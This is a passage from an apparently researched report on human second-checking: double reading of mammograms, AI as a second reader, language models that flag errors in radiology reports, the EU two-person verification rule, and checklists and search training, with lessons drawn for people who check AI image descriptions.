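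Clinics also differ in how they settle disagreements between readers. Some recall a woman for further tests if either reader flags her mammogram. In others, two radiologists discuss the case and reach a consensus, or a third reader decides (arbitration). An organisation that had two people check each AI draft would face the same choice when one approved it and the other objected.

### When both readers miss the same thing

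Suppose that each reader misses 30% of cancers. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. In practice, readers tend to miss some of the same cancers because those cancers are faint. A correlation, ρ, measures this overlap. It is 0 when misses coincide only by chance and 1 when the two readers miss exactly the same cancers. If each reader misses a share p, the share that both miss is

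p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each reader misses 30% of cancers (p = 0.3) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), both readers miss 0.09 + 0.105, or 19.5%, of cancers. The second reader then catches about a third of the cancers that the first reader missed, instead of the 70% expected if their misses were independent.

A second reader also adds false alarms. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that each reader wrongly flags 10% of normal cases, that the first two readers' false alarms are as correlated as their misses, and that a third reader is as accurate as the others and makes independent errors.

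| Rule | Missed, ρ = 0 | False alarms, ρ = 0 | Missed, ρ = 0.5 | False alarms, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Flag if either reader flags | 9% | 19% | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Flag only if both flag | 51% | 1% | 40.5% | 5.5% |
| Third reader settles disagreements | 21.6% | 2.8% | 25.8% | 6.4% |

The either-flags rule catches the most cancers but nearly doubles false alarms when the readers are independent. Arbitration is the only rule in the table that catches more cancers than a single reader and also raises fewer false alarms. Its advantage is probably smaller in real clinics, because the cases two readers disagree on are harder than average and the third reader will get more of them wrong.

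In the earlier stream of 10,000 AI outputs, 100 of which contain an error, a second independent checker would catch 21 more errors under the either-flags rule and wrongly flag 891 more correct outputs. If the two checkers' decisions had a correlation of 0.5, both numbers would halve. Each extra error caught would still come with about 42 extra false alarms, but would take twice as much checking to find.

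The correlation should depend on why people miss things. In the letter searches described earlier, people missed clearly visible targets almost at random, but they missed some of the faint targets twice. A second checker should therefore help most when the first had a momentary lapse, and least when nearly everyone finds the error hard to see.

### What double reading gains and costs

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 screening mammograms that two radiologists had read independently. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer.

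The second reader thus recalled about 6.5 women without cancer for each additional cancer, compared with 3.8 for the first reader. Finding each additional cancer took about 1,200 extra readings. These cancers may also be less dangerous on average. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes an English analysis in which cancers that only the second reader detected were smaller and less aggressive, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. Finding them early may save some lives, but some of these cancers might never have caused harm.

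The English analysis also found that double reading with arbitration led to fewer recalls and more detected cancers than single reading would have, as in the table's last row. Double reading therefore does not have to increase false alarms.

Consensus discussions can also have a large effect. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, one or both radiologists flagged 7.4% of women, but the clinic recalled only 2.9% after a consensus discussion (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Nobody yet knows how many cancers those discussions wrongly dismissed, because the trial did not test the women the clinic did not recall.

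Double reading still leaves many cancers undetected. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from the German programme, in which two readers detected about 70–72% of cancers. Some of the rest were probably invisible at screening, so the readers probably overlooked a smaller share of the visible cancers. Still, the 28–30% that went undetected is far more than the 9% that the simplest calculation would suggest.

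Outside breast screening, the second reader is often a senior radiologist reviewing a trainee's report. In the overnight reports described earlier, consultants found a discrepancy that would change treatment for about one patient in 18. These consultants were more experienced than the people they checked, so a second reader who is only as skilled as the first might help less.

When two readers disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is right. Massachusetts General Hospital radiologists who reread CT scans disagreed with their own earlier reports at least as often as with their colleagues'. A hospital that double-read every scan would have to arbitrate many disagreements.

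### AI as one of the two readers

Dembrower's team had two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's marks visible and decided whether to recall the woman. The team could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

| Initial readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
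|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist with AI found 11 more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4% fewer recalls but 21% more discussions. AI seems to have helped because it missed different cancers than the radiologists did. Adding AI to the two radiologists increased the number of cancers found by 19. Adding a second radiologist to the first radiologist and AI increased it by only eight, and led to 1,030 more discussions and 160 more recalls.

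Radiologists still decided whom to recall in the row for AI alone, so it does not describe screening without people. They discussed those decisions and could benefit from a colleague's earlier flag. The numbers compare only detected cancers, so they don't show how many cancers no reader detected. Lunit, which makes the AI, reimbursed the hospital's study costs.

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. The AI scored every mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, compared with standard double reading, this approach reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29%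 more cancers.

The final results came out in January 2026, after two years of follow-up. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The 12% reduction could be due to chance, since the results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. But the results make it unlikely that reducing the number of human readings did serious harm.

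According to the cancer news site ecancer, screening with AI in the trial found 338 cancers and was followed by 82 interval cancers, while standard screening found 262 and was followed by 93. The groups were almost the same size, so AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but prevented at most about 11 from appearing in the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have appeared later or not at all. They still count as detections, which partly explains the higher sensitivity with AI mentioned earlier.

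Studies in other countries also report more cancers detected with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives detection rates in Denmark of 8.2 per 1,000 with AI and 7.0 without it. In a German study of 463,094 women, the rates were 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it. False positives fell in Denmark, while recalls in Germany stayed about the same. Neither study assigned women to AI at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

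AI's role varies so much between trials that a single average is not very informative. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, combined MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study in which AI supported a single reader. The pooled detection rate was 13% higher with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 17% lower to 55% higher. The reviewers advised against using the pooled figure because the trials addressed different questions.

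AI triage also limits what a second reader can catch. A Norwegian study in the paper on AI versions found that the system gave its highest score to about 45% of interval cancers on the earlier screening mammograms, when screening had not detected them. The rest received lower scores, so under MASAI's rule only one radiologist would have read those mammograms.

### Do people trust an AI's first opinion more than a colleague's?

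The first opinion in these trials was usually hidden from the next reader. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested the effect of showing it. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw boxes that either an AI system or one of five other radiologists had drawn around suspicious areas. In half of the cases, the researchers told them who had drawn the boxes. The second reader could accept, remove or add boxes, and made the final decision.

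| First reader | Stage | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | First reading | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| AI | After second reader | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist | First reading | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Radiologist | After second reader | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

Second readers overturned wrong first opinions more readily when those opinions came from the AI than when they came from a radiologist. After the researchers adjusted for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI gave that opinion. But final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8%) than with a radiologist (85.0%), because the AI raised many more false alarms and the second readers removed only some of them.

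Scepticism about the AI also did harm. Second readers dismissed 13 correctly marked cancers, all marked by the AI rather than a colleague. Each group had roughly 184 readings of breasts with cancer, so without those dismissals, sensitivity in the AI group would have been about 92%, close to the 90.7% in the other group. The second readers do not seem to have relied more on the AI than on a colleague when a breast was left unmarked. By the same calculation, they missed about 14 cancers that the AI had also missed and about 18 that a colleague had also missed.

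Second readers missed 32 of the 52 cancers that first readers had missed, which implies a correlation of about 0.6. Some cancers were hard to see, but seeing an unmarked image may also have discouraged the second readers from looking further. The correlation could therefore be lower for independent readers.

The study has other limits. Cancer was far more common than in screening, the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and the results depend on one setting of one AI system. At a realistic cancer rate, the researchers estimated 208 recalls per 1,000 women with the AI and 168 without it, several times the rates in the Dutch and Swedish studies. The AI's maker, Hera-MI, is among the study's affiliations.

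Radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD also seemed wary of AI. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the discussion panels recalled 4.6% of women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Cancer was confirmed in 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag and 3.4% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag. Multiplying the rates gives about 1.0 confirmed cancer per 100 AI flags and 0.5 per 100 flags from a single radiologist. The panels may therefore have given the AI too little weight, although they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious in the mammograms that only the AI had flagged.

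*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found the opposite bias among teachers. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was either too harsh, for work that deserved 8, or too lenient, for work that deserved 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and the other half that an AI had.

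When the grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had graded the work, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After statistical adjustment, this distance was 22% larger with the AI label. For lenient grades, the label made no clear difference. The effect for harsh grades is only about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, but the task was easy because the teachers had a list showing which of the five answers were correct.

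In *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Monash Business School that people take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Perceived ability statistically accounted for much of the effect, but teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader even when the grade was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

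What people knew about the AI may explain the two studies better than strictness does. Sossavi's radiologists had read a summary of its performance and common mistakes and practised on ten cases before they saw its marks on many mammograms. The teachers saw one grade and had no evidence about the AI's accuracy. Strictness cannot explain both studies, because a false alarm on a mammogram is a strict error, and the radiologists corrected false alarms more often when they came from the AI.

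The errors also differed in the radiology study. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. If the AI made more easily recognised errors than radiologists did, second readers would correct the AI more often than they corrected radiologists, even if they trusted both equally. Goulas and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the error identical and changing only its label. A similar test in radiology would show second readers the same wrong marks, randomly attributed to an AI or a colleague.

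Second readers seemed to benefit from being told who had made the first reading. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they didn't. These figures combine human and AI first readers, so they don't show that an AI label alone makes people more careful.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, but also treated them as independent of their own reading. If both opinions come from the same visible features, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent opinions. A similar AI's approval should therefore only slightly reassure a checker who already finds a draft convincing.

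### Can software be the second checker?

Language models can find many errors in the text of a radiology report. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, tested one on 95,582 real reports, 4.6% of which contained an error. The model flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of its flags were correct. On 300 faulty reports, it identified and correctly classified 96% of the errors, while three radiologists managed 45–67%. The model took about 6 seconds per report, compared with about a minute for the radiologists.

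The model looked for errors such as confusing left and right, or leaving a finding from the detailed description out of the conclusion. It did not see the images. It would probably miss the errors in the opening example, because no sentence mentions the nodule, and a false sentence about fluid looks fine if the rest of the report is consistent with it.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, likewise excluded errors that a reader would need the image to confirm. Their best model, DeepSeek-R1, found 89% of the errors in the main test set. On a smaller set it found 83%, about the same as the radiologists' 78–80%. However, the researchers had used models including DeepSeek-R1 to suggest errors for the answer key. A senior radiologist made the final decisions, but errors that neither the model nor the radiologists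 noticed would not have lowered DeepSeek-R1's score.

False alarms may be a bigger problem in routine use. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), Shen, Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 caught 84.4% of planted errors when half the reports were faulty. On 800 real reports it found 117 genuine errors, but only 56.5% of its alerts were correct, which means about 90 false alerts, or one for every nine reports. Radiologists might still accept this, since an alert that points to one sentence takes little time to dismiss.

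*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, October 2026) tested software that checks an AI's work before it enters the record. Six language models were given simulated office tasks, such as recording whether a doctor had been told about an urgent finding. With only basic access controls, 19.4% of attempts led to a serious error. Fixed rules, such as checking that a cited document belonged to the right examination, reduced this to 16.7%, although that drop could be due to chance. Adding a language model as a checker reduced it to 13.2%.

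The two layers together prevented about a third of serious errors, but 68% of the actions they blocked were correct. The models could revise and resubmit their work, so these blocks did not measurably reduce how many tasks they completed. A person who had to review every block would lose more time.

Some tasks included a plausible but misleading document, such as a letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Even with both safeguards, 17.4% of those attempts ended in a serious error. The models opened the misleading document equally often whether or not they later made an error, and 58% of their false written statements cited that document. These errors resemble decision errors in radiology, because the models usually had the relevant information but misjudged it. In a smaller test with two of the models, a more capable checker did not reduce errors further.

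Different AI models can also fail on the same cases. Without the extra safeguards, 21 of the 48 scenarios caused no serious errors in any of the six models, while three caused serious errors in all six. If the models failed independently, all six would be expected to fail together in fewer than one scenario, even if each failed in 39% of scenarios, which is about the most that the average error rate allows. Using a model from another company therefore does not guarantee an independent second opinion.

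A vision-language model could check the image as well as the text, but the wording of a draft might mislead it. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a test of ten models on radiology questions with four answer choices. On questions with images, the models averaged 59.5% correct, but only 14.6% when the question included a confident but misleading statement. Guessing would average 25%, so the models must often have followed the statement. Warnings and examples restored only part of the lost accuracy.

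A checking model that reads an AI draft before examining the image may repeat the draft's errors, because the draft states them confidently. Developers could instead have the checking model list its own findings before it reads the draft, then compare the two. It could then also catch findings the draft omitted, but not those that both models failed to recognise.

### The EU's two-person rule

The EU AI Act requires two human checkers for one kind of AI output. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where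 it would be disproportionate.

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, along with other obligations for high-risk systems of this type. The rule does not apply to radiology reports or image descriptions.

Requiring both people to confirm a match is the strictest rule in the earlier table, and it suits a task in which a false match could get the wrong person detained. If each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, both would confirm 1% with independent errors and 5.5% with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. The correlation could be high because both people see the same blurred face next to the same suggested identity.

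According to the Act's explanatory text, it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. The logs would then show that two people had confirmed the match, but not whether the second had already seen the first person's answer. An organisation that wanted the full benefit of a second check would hide each person's decision from the other and include some known false matches to measure how often both accept the same one.

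## Do checklists, search training and gaze feedback help?

Having two people check every output roughly doubles the work, so helping one checker search better would take less effort. Radiologists and psychologists have tried to improve searching with checklists, training in how to search, and feedback on where a person has looked.

### Checklists for radiologists

The case for a checklist came from Berbaum's earlier work, in which radiologists talked through their search of chest X-rays. A first finding did not make these radiologists more likely to miss a second, perhaps because each had made up an informal checklist to help them keep talking. In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* ("SOS" stands for satisfaction of search), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) gave another 20 radiologists a formal checklist and the same 57 X-rays, each shown with and without an added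 nodule.

The nodule also did not measurably reduce detection of the other abnormalities when radiologists used the checklist. But their area under the ROC curve averaged 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the radiologists who had talked. Neither group read as they normally would, so we can't tell whether the checklist was worse than having none. Berbaum and colleagues suggest that talking let radiologists search in their own way, while the checklist imposed a different one.

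According to AuntMinnie's *A checklist*, 18 of the 20 radiologists found the checklist tedious and time-consuming. The half who said they would consider using one had performed worse than the others (0.64 compared with 0.71).

The radiologists also had to turn away from the X-ray to use the checklist. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, avoided this by testing a spoken checklist with 20 radiologists and 64 X-rays. Adding a nodule to an X-ray still made the radiologists much more reluctant to report anything else. This may be because a list of places to look does not change how much evidence a reader demands before reporting a finding.

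Medical students have less of a routine to disrupt. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017) asked 40 students to report on 18 chest X-rays, and gave half of them a checklist of anatomical areas, pitfalls and commonly missed diagnoses. On the 13 X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities and the others found 41.9%, a difference of about one abnormality for every four X-rays.

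The checklist made no clear difference on the other five X-rays, which had one abnormality or none. Students earned points for each abnormality they found and apparently lost none for wrong guesses, so part of the gain could have come from reporting more findings. The students rated the checklist as moderately time-consuming, but the researchers did not measure the extra time.

### How an item-by-item check differs from a reminder

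Laboratory experiments from 2020 give a better idea of what a checklist has to make people do. The experiments used the mixed hybrid search task described earlier, in which people look for both specific objects and broad categories and miss far more of the category objects. The researchers tried three remedies, with 11 or 12 volunteers in each experiment.

The first remedy was a reminder every ten searches. Volunteers saw a display with a red box around one object and only had to say whether that object was a target. They recognised 98% of the category objects in the boxes, so they had evidently not forgotten what they were looking for, but they still missed 30% of category objects when they had to search. Even with only one category to remember, they missed 26%.

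In the test of the second remedy, volunteers said first whether each display contained any of the specific objects, and then whether it contained anything from the categories. They missed 35% of the category objects. The first answer took a little over two seconds and the second about one second more, so the second question seems to have prompted only a brief extra search.

The third remedy was to list all six targets beside the display and require a "yes" or "no" for each. Misses of category objects fell to about 18%. Responses took 8.5 seconds on average, compared with roughly three seconds for the two-question version. Some of the improvement may have come from targets being more common, since people miss fewer targets when they appear more often, and 70% of these displays contained a target, compared with 50% in the other experiments.

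A reminder refreshes the memory, but forgetting was not the problem. People can easily answer a general question such as "Is there anything else?" from an overall impression, whereas "Is there an animal?" gives them something definite to look for. Requiring a separate answer for each target also makes it harder to skip one. But people can still click "no" without looking properly, which may be why the volunteers missed nearly one in five category objects even with the list. The list did not remove satisfaction of search either. Volunteers missed 1.3% of specific objects that appeared alone and 4.5% when there were two.

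How much a checklist would slow radiologists in a clinic depends on whether it adds a fixed amount of time or multiplies the reading time. For a radiologist who spends 60 seconds on an X-ray, five more seconds would hardly matter, but nearly tripling the time, as happened in the laboratory, would be unacceptable. The list would also have to be short, because a chest or abdomen can contain so many incidental findings that the researchers expected clinicians to rebel against confirming or ruling out each one.

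### Do checklist-style templates reduce real misses?

Many radiology departments already use report templates that work somewhat like checklists, listing the structures or findings a report must cover. Powell, Silberzweig and colleagues (2012), in *Checklists May Be Safe, But They Don’t Teach*, studied a template for CT scans of the face at two training programmes. Where the template was compulsory, the share of scans on which trainees missed something important rose from 15.7% in the year before to 27.2% in the six months after. At the other programme, where trainees used the template for only 2.7% of scans, the share rose from 16.5% to 20.6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

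Something else may have changed at the first programme, such as the trainees themselves or how carefully their supervisors recorded misses. But its trainees missed something on 21% of the 62 scans they reported without the template and, by implication, on about 28% of those they reported with it. They may have skipped the template on easier scans, so this comparison isn't conclusive. Half of the 18 trainees who answered a survey said the template hindered their search.

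*Structured reporting in radiology* (Nobel, van Geel and Robben, 2021) reviewed 63 studies and found the evidence weak overall. In one of them, a checklist template for CT scans of the neck reduced missed findings other than fractures but did not change the number of missed fractures. Radiologists reading these scans after an injury presumably look for fractures anyway, so the template may have helped with findings they were less likely to think of. In the only study the reviewers graded as strong evidence, a point-and-click reporting system did not make reports on MRI scans for possible stroke more accurate or complete.

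Many of the favourable studies measured whether reports included the details another doctor needed, such as how far a known tumour had spread. A template can make reports more complete in this way without helping anyone find a tumour. It may also draw attention away from anything it leaves out, as Khoobi's eye-tracking study suggested.

### Teaching people how to search

Textbooks often tell students to inspect a chest X-ray in a fixed order, for example starting with the windpipe and ending with the bones. This is supposed to make them look at more of the image and so miss less.

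In *Systematic viewing in radiology* (2015), Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues tested both parts of this reasoning. They randomly assigned 75 second-year medical students to one of three half-hour training videos, which all explained the same diseases. The first video taught students to inspect an X-ray in a fixed order, the second to divide it into nine segments and inspect them all, and the third to look at whatever attracted their attention. The students then marked abnormalities on 22 X-rays while an eye-tracker recorded their gaze.

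| Training | Share of image viewed | Abnormalities found | Time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever attracts attention | 59.7% | 47% | 47 seconds |
| Fixed order | 64.6% | 45% | 60 seconds |
| All nine segments | 66.7% | 39% | 51 seconds |

Students who inspected all nine segments looked at more of the image than students who let their attention guide them, but they found fewer abnormalities. The radiologists in Carmody's study found no more nodules when they viewed chest films in separate parts. The fixed viewing order did not improve detection, and its effects on coverage and time could be due to chance.

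Experts don't seem to rely on looking at the whole image either. When Kok and colleagues showed five normal X-rays to people with different levels of experience, radiologists viewed them in a more consistent order than students did. But the radiologists looked at 49.6% of each image, compared with 62.9% for students, and took less than half as long.

Van Geel, Kok and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching Systematic Viewing to Final-Year Medical Students Improves Systematicity but Not Coverage*, found much the same with 60 older students. Students taught to view images in a fixed order became more systematic, but they did not look at more of the image or find more abnormalities than students taught without one. Both groups found more abnormalities after training, so learning what diseases look like probably helped more than learning where to look.

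In one experiment, physician assistant trainees got better at detecting lung nodules after they learned a search pattern for the lungs. The area under a version of the ROC curve that also scores location rose by 0.15. A comparison group did not improve significantly, but it had no training between its two tests, so the first group's improvement may have come from extra teaching of any kind.

Some search methods can make readers miss more. In *The Effect of Teaching Search Strategies on Perceptual Performance* (2017), 19 junior radiology residents looked for lung nodules in CT scans. They found an average of 15.3 nodules when they searched freely and 10.7 when they had to scan each slice fully before moving on. When they had to "drill" through the slices one area at a time, they found 16.3, which was not a clear improvement, but their false alarms fell from 12.5 to 7.3.

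Kok and colleagues suggest teaching students to check their conclusions systematically rather than to search systematically. Their later paper on checklists cites research in heart and lung medicine in which verifying a diagnosis with a checklist improved accuracy, but only when people could re-examine the evidence.

### Showing readers where they have looked

Radiologists often look for a long time at a nodule they don't report, so a recording of their gaze might show where they should look again. In 1990, Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski marked the places on chest X-rays where readers' eyes had rested for a long time and gave the readers a second look, which improved their detection of nodules.

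Later attempts at gaze feedback did not help. In *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, Drew and Williams (2017) ran six experiments in which people could see which areas they had or had not examined. In *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) also marked the areas people had already searched.

The newer studies gave people different information from the 1990 study, so they don't directly replicate it. Their maps of searched areas can only help with targets the person never looked at. Kundel's method sent readers back to places they had already examined, so it could help with decision errors. The newer results give reason to doubt that showing checkers which parts of an image they skipped would help much, but they don't overturn the 1990 finding.

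### CoRaX

Wu, Nguyen and Awasthi (2025) argue that existing AI systems offer little help with finding errors after a radiologist has interpreted an image. Their group developed CoRaX (Collaborative Radiology Expert) to do this for chest X-rays. CoRaX compares the radiologist's report with an AI model's predictions of which abnormalities the X-ray contains. It also uses the radiologist's recorded gaze to estimate whether they looked at the relevant area. If the report seems to omit something, CoRaX marks a region, names the suspected abnormality and leaves the decision to the radiologist.

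In *Collaborative Integration of AI and Human Expertise to Improve Detection of Chest*, Awasthi, Le and colleagues (2025) tested CoRaX on existing public datasets. They simulated misses by masking abnormalities, chosen either at random or because they were harder to see. According to RSNA's *Collaborative AI Targets Perceptual Misses in Chest Radiography*, CoRaX corrected about 21% of the random misses and nearly 35% of the harder ones. It made nine false referrals in the random test and ten in the harder one.

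Those correction rates may be too low. RSNA also reports that the masking affected about 28% of abnormalities in the first test and nearly 44% in the second, and that CoRaX left 22 and 31 misses uncorrected. These numbers are also consistent with the 21% and 35% being shares of all abnormalities, masked or not. In that case, CoRaX would have corrected 75% to 80% of the simulated misses.

An RSNA article reports that radiologists accepted 86% of the referrals in the first test and 78% in the second, but also that nobody had yet validated CoRaX with radiologists in practice. The study was retrospective, so the acceptance rates probably came from a comparison with existing data rather than from radiologists responding to live alerts. They don't show how often a radiologist who had missed something would change the report.

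The simulation may also have made the gaze data unusually helpful. If the original radiologists had reported the abnormalities that the researchers later masked, their gaze recordings would show how people look at findings they notice. Manning's radiologists looked at the nodules they missed for about half as long as the ones they found. The test covered five types of abnormality, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung, but not nodules like the one in the opening example.

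### A checklist for one image description

No published experiment appears to have tested a checklist for people who compare AI image descriptions with the images. The checklist below is an inference from the studies of radiologists, students and laboratory volunteers.

A blind person might use a description of the earlier kitchen counter photograph to judge whether the kitchen is safe. The description reads: "A kettle stands on the counter. A closed bottle of bleach stands beside the kettle." But the bottle is open, and the description leaves out a lit gas ring.

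The checker first splits the text into separate claims. For each one, they mark the part of the photograph that would settle it and label the claim "supported", "contradicted" or "can't tell". They then hide the text and search the photograph for a short list of hazards, recording "yes" or "no" for each.

| Part | Item | Region to mark | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | There is a kettle on the counter | Kettle | Supported |
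| Claims | There is a bottle beside it | Bottle and kettle | Supported |
| Claims | The bottle contains bleach | Label | Supported |
| Claims | The bottle is closed | Top of the bottle | Contradicted |
| Omissions | Is there a flame or hot surface? | Gas ring | Yes, and the text omits it |
| Omissions | Is there an exposed blade? | None found | No |
| Omissions | Is there a spill? | None found | No |

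Splitting the sentence about the bleach matters because two of its three claims are true, and a checker who confirms those could easily approve the whole sentence. Marking the top of the bottle should prevent a search error, since the checker has to look there to draw the mark. *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images*, by Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, provides some evidence for marking. When readers saw chest X-rays only briefly, telling them in advance where to look for a tumour helped less than telling them and also circling the place on the image. When they had longer, the circle kept their eyes within a smaller area and helped them look directly at the tumour.

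In that experiment, the researchers chose where to put the circle, but a checker has to choose the region and could mark the whole bottle without noticing the missing cap. If software chose the region, it could make the same mistake or mark the wrong object. A checker who looks at the right place may still make a decision error, though the "can't tell" option lets them record any doubt.

The checker needs a list of hazards because the two-question experiment suggests that a general question about omissions would probably help little. The list has to suit the purpose of the description, since someone buying the kettle online would need to know about dents and missing parts instead. The checker may still miss anything the list leaves out. Looking for the listed items before reading the description might work better, because the text could not yet narrow the search, but nobody has compared the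 two orders for this task either.

The checklist would also be slow. Participants in the Fudan study took about 12 seconds to judge one sentence, so a five-sentence description would take about a minute before the checker began to look for omissions. For 10,000 descriptions, that is about 167 hours. An organisation might reasonably reserve the full checklist for images where an error could hurt someone, such as photographs of medicines or household hazards.

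## Which findings carry over to AI review, and which do not?

The checklist for the kitchen photograph relies on studies of people who were mostly looking for disease, or for letters on a screen. How well their findings apply to checking AI outputs depends on how similar the tasks are. The table compares ordinary radiology with two kinds of checking.

| Feature | Radiologist reading for disease | Radiologist checking a draft report | Lay person checking an image description |
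|---|---|---|---|
| What the person seeks | Signs of disease | Mismatches between draft and image | Mismatches between description and photograph |
| Is the target named? | Rarely | Yes for false statements, no for omissions | Yes for false statements, no for omissions |
| How often it occurs | 3–4 cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
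| Training | Years of reading images | Years of reading images, less of checking drafts | None in checking, but everyday scenes are familiar |
| Time per case | Typically 30–90 seconds for an X-ray | About 20 seconds for a chest X-ray in Hong's study | About 12 seconds per sentence in the Fudan study |
| Feedback | Late and incomplete | Late and incomplete | Usually none |
| Is the truth ever learned? | Sometimes, from a biopsy or a later scan | Sometimes, from a biopsy or a later scan | Usually visible in the photograph |

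Radiologists look for disease in a patient, but people checking multimodal AI outputs look for mismatches between a text and an image, so they can also fail by misreading the text. Someone who sees fluid on the X-ray but skims past the "no" in "no pleural effusion" will approve an error despite reading the image correctly. In the study by Kates and colleagues, most of the physicians who read the misplaced eye examination did not mention it, although there was no image to distract them.

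Cancer is always rare in a screening programme, but an AI system's errors may be rare or may appear in most of its outputs. The low-prevalence effect should therefore matter a great deal when the model makes few errors and hardly at all when it makes many.

Lay people who review AI outputs have no training in checking, unlike radiologists, but this difference may matter less than it seems. A lay person has looked at kitchens all their life, so they may take in a photograph of a kitchen at a glance, much as a radiologist takes in a chest X-ray. They would not have that advantage with a photograph of an unfamiliar machine.

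A radiologist's reading time depends mainly on the image. Checking an AI's description of an image also takes longer as the text gets longer, so many checkers would presumably start to skim a long description.

Feedback is slow in radiology because disease is rare. The ten mammogram readers in *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013) interpreted a median of 6,000 examinations a year. At the paper's cited rate of about seven cancers per 1,000 women, a reader with that workload would see about 42 cancers a year. It can take years to establish whether a reader meets the national standard, so some screening programmes also use test sets that give readers immediate feedback. An organisation that checks thousands of AI outputs could get similar information about its reviewers within days by planting known errors among them.

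Researchers can also establish the correct answer more easily for an everyday photograph than for a medical image. Wolfe points out that a patient whose cancer a radiologist misses may never return to the clinic, so the researcher never learns of the error. He adds that it is surprisingly hard to get a group of radiologists to agree that a "normal" chest X-ray shows nothing suspicious. Several people can usually settle whether a bottle in a photograph is open, although some details remain uncertain, as with the boat in the Fudan study. Studies of lay checking should therefore be much easier to run than studies of radiologists, yet there are far fewer of them.

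### Named claims and open-ended searches

The biggest difference for a checker is whether the AI's draft mentions what they need to check. If the draft omits a nodule, looking for it is very close to a radiologist's ordinary task, so findings about incomplete search and unexpected abnormalities should apply to omissions with little change.

Someone checking a named claim knows when they have finished, but someone searching for omissions does not. Wolfe compares deciding when to stop searching to picking blueberries. An efficient picker leaves a bush when it yields fewer berries than the average bush in the field, even though some berries remain. A checker with a long queue of drafts could do the same and move on from an image that seems to be yielding nothing, which would be dangerous if the draft had omitted a cancer.

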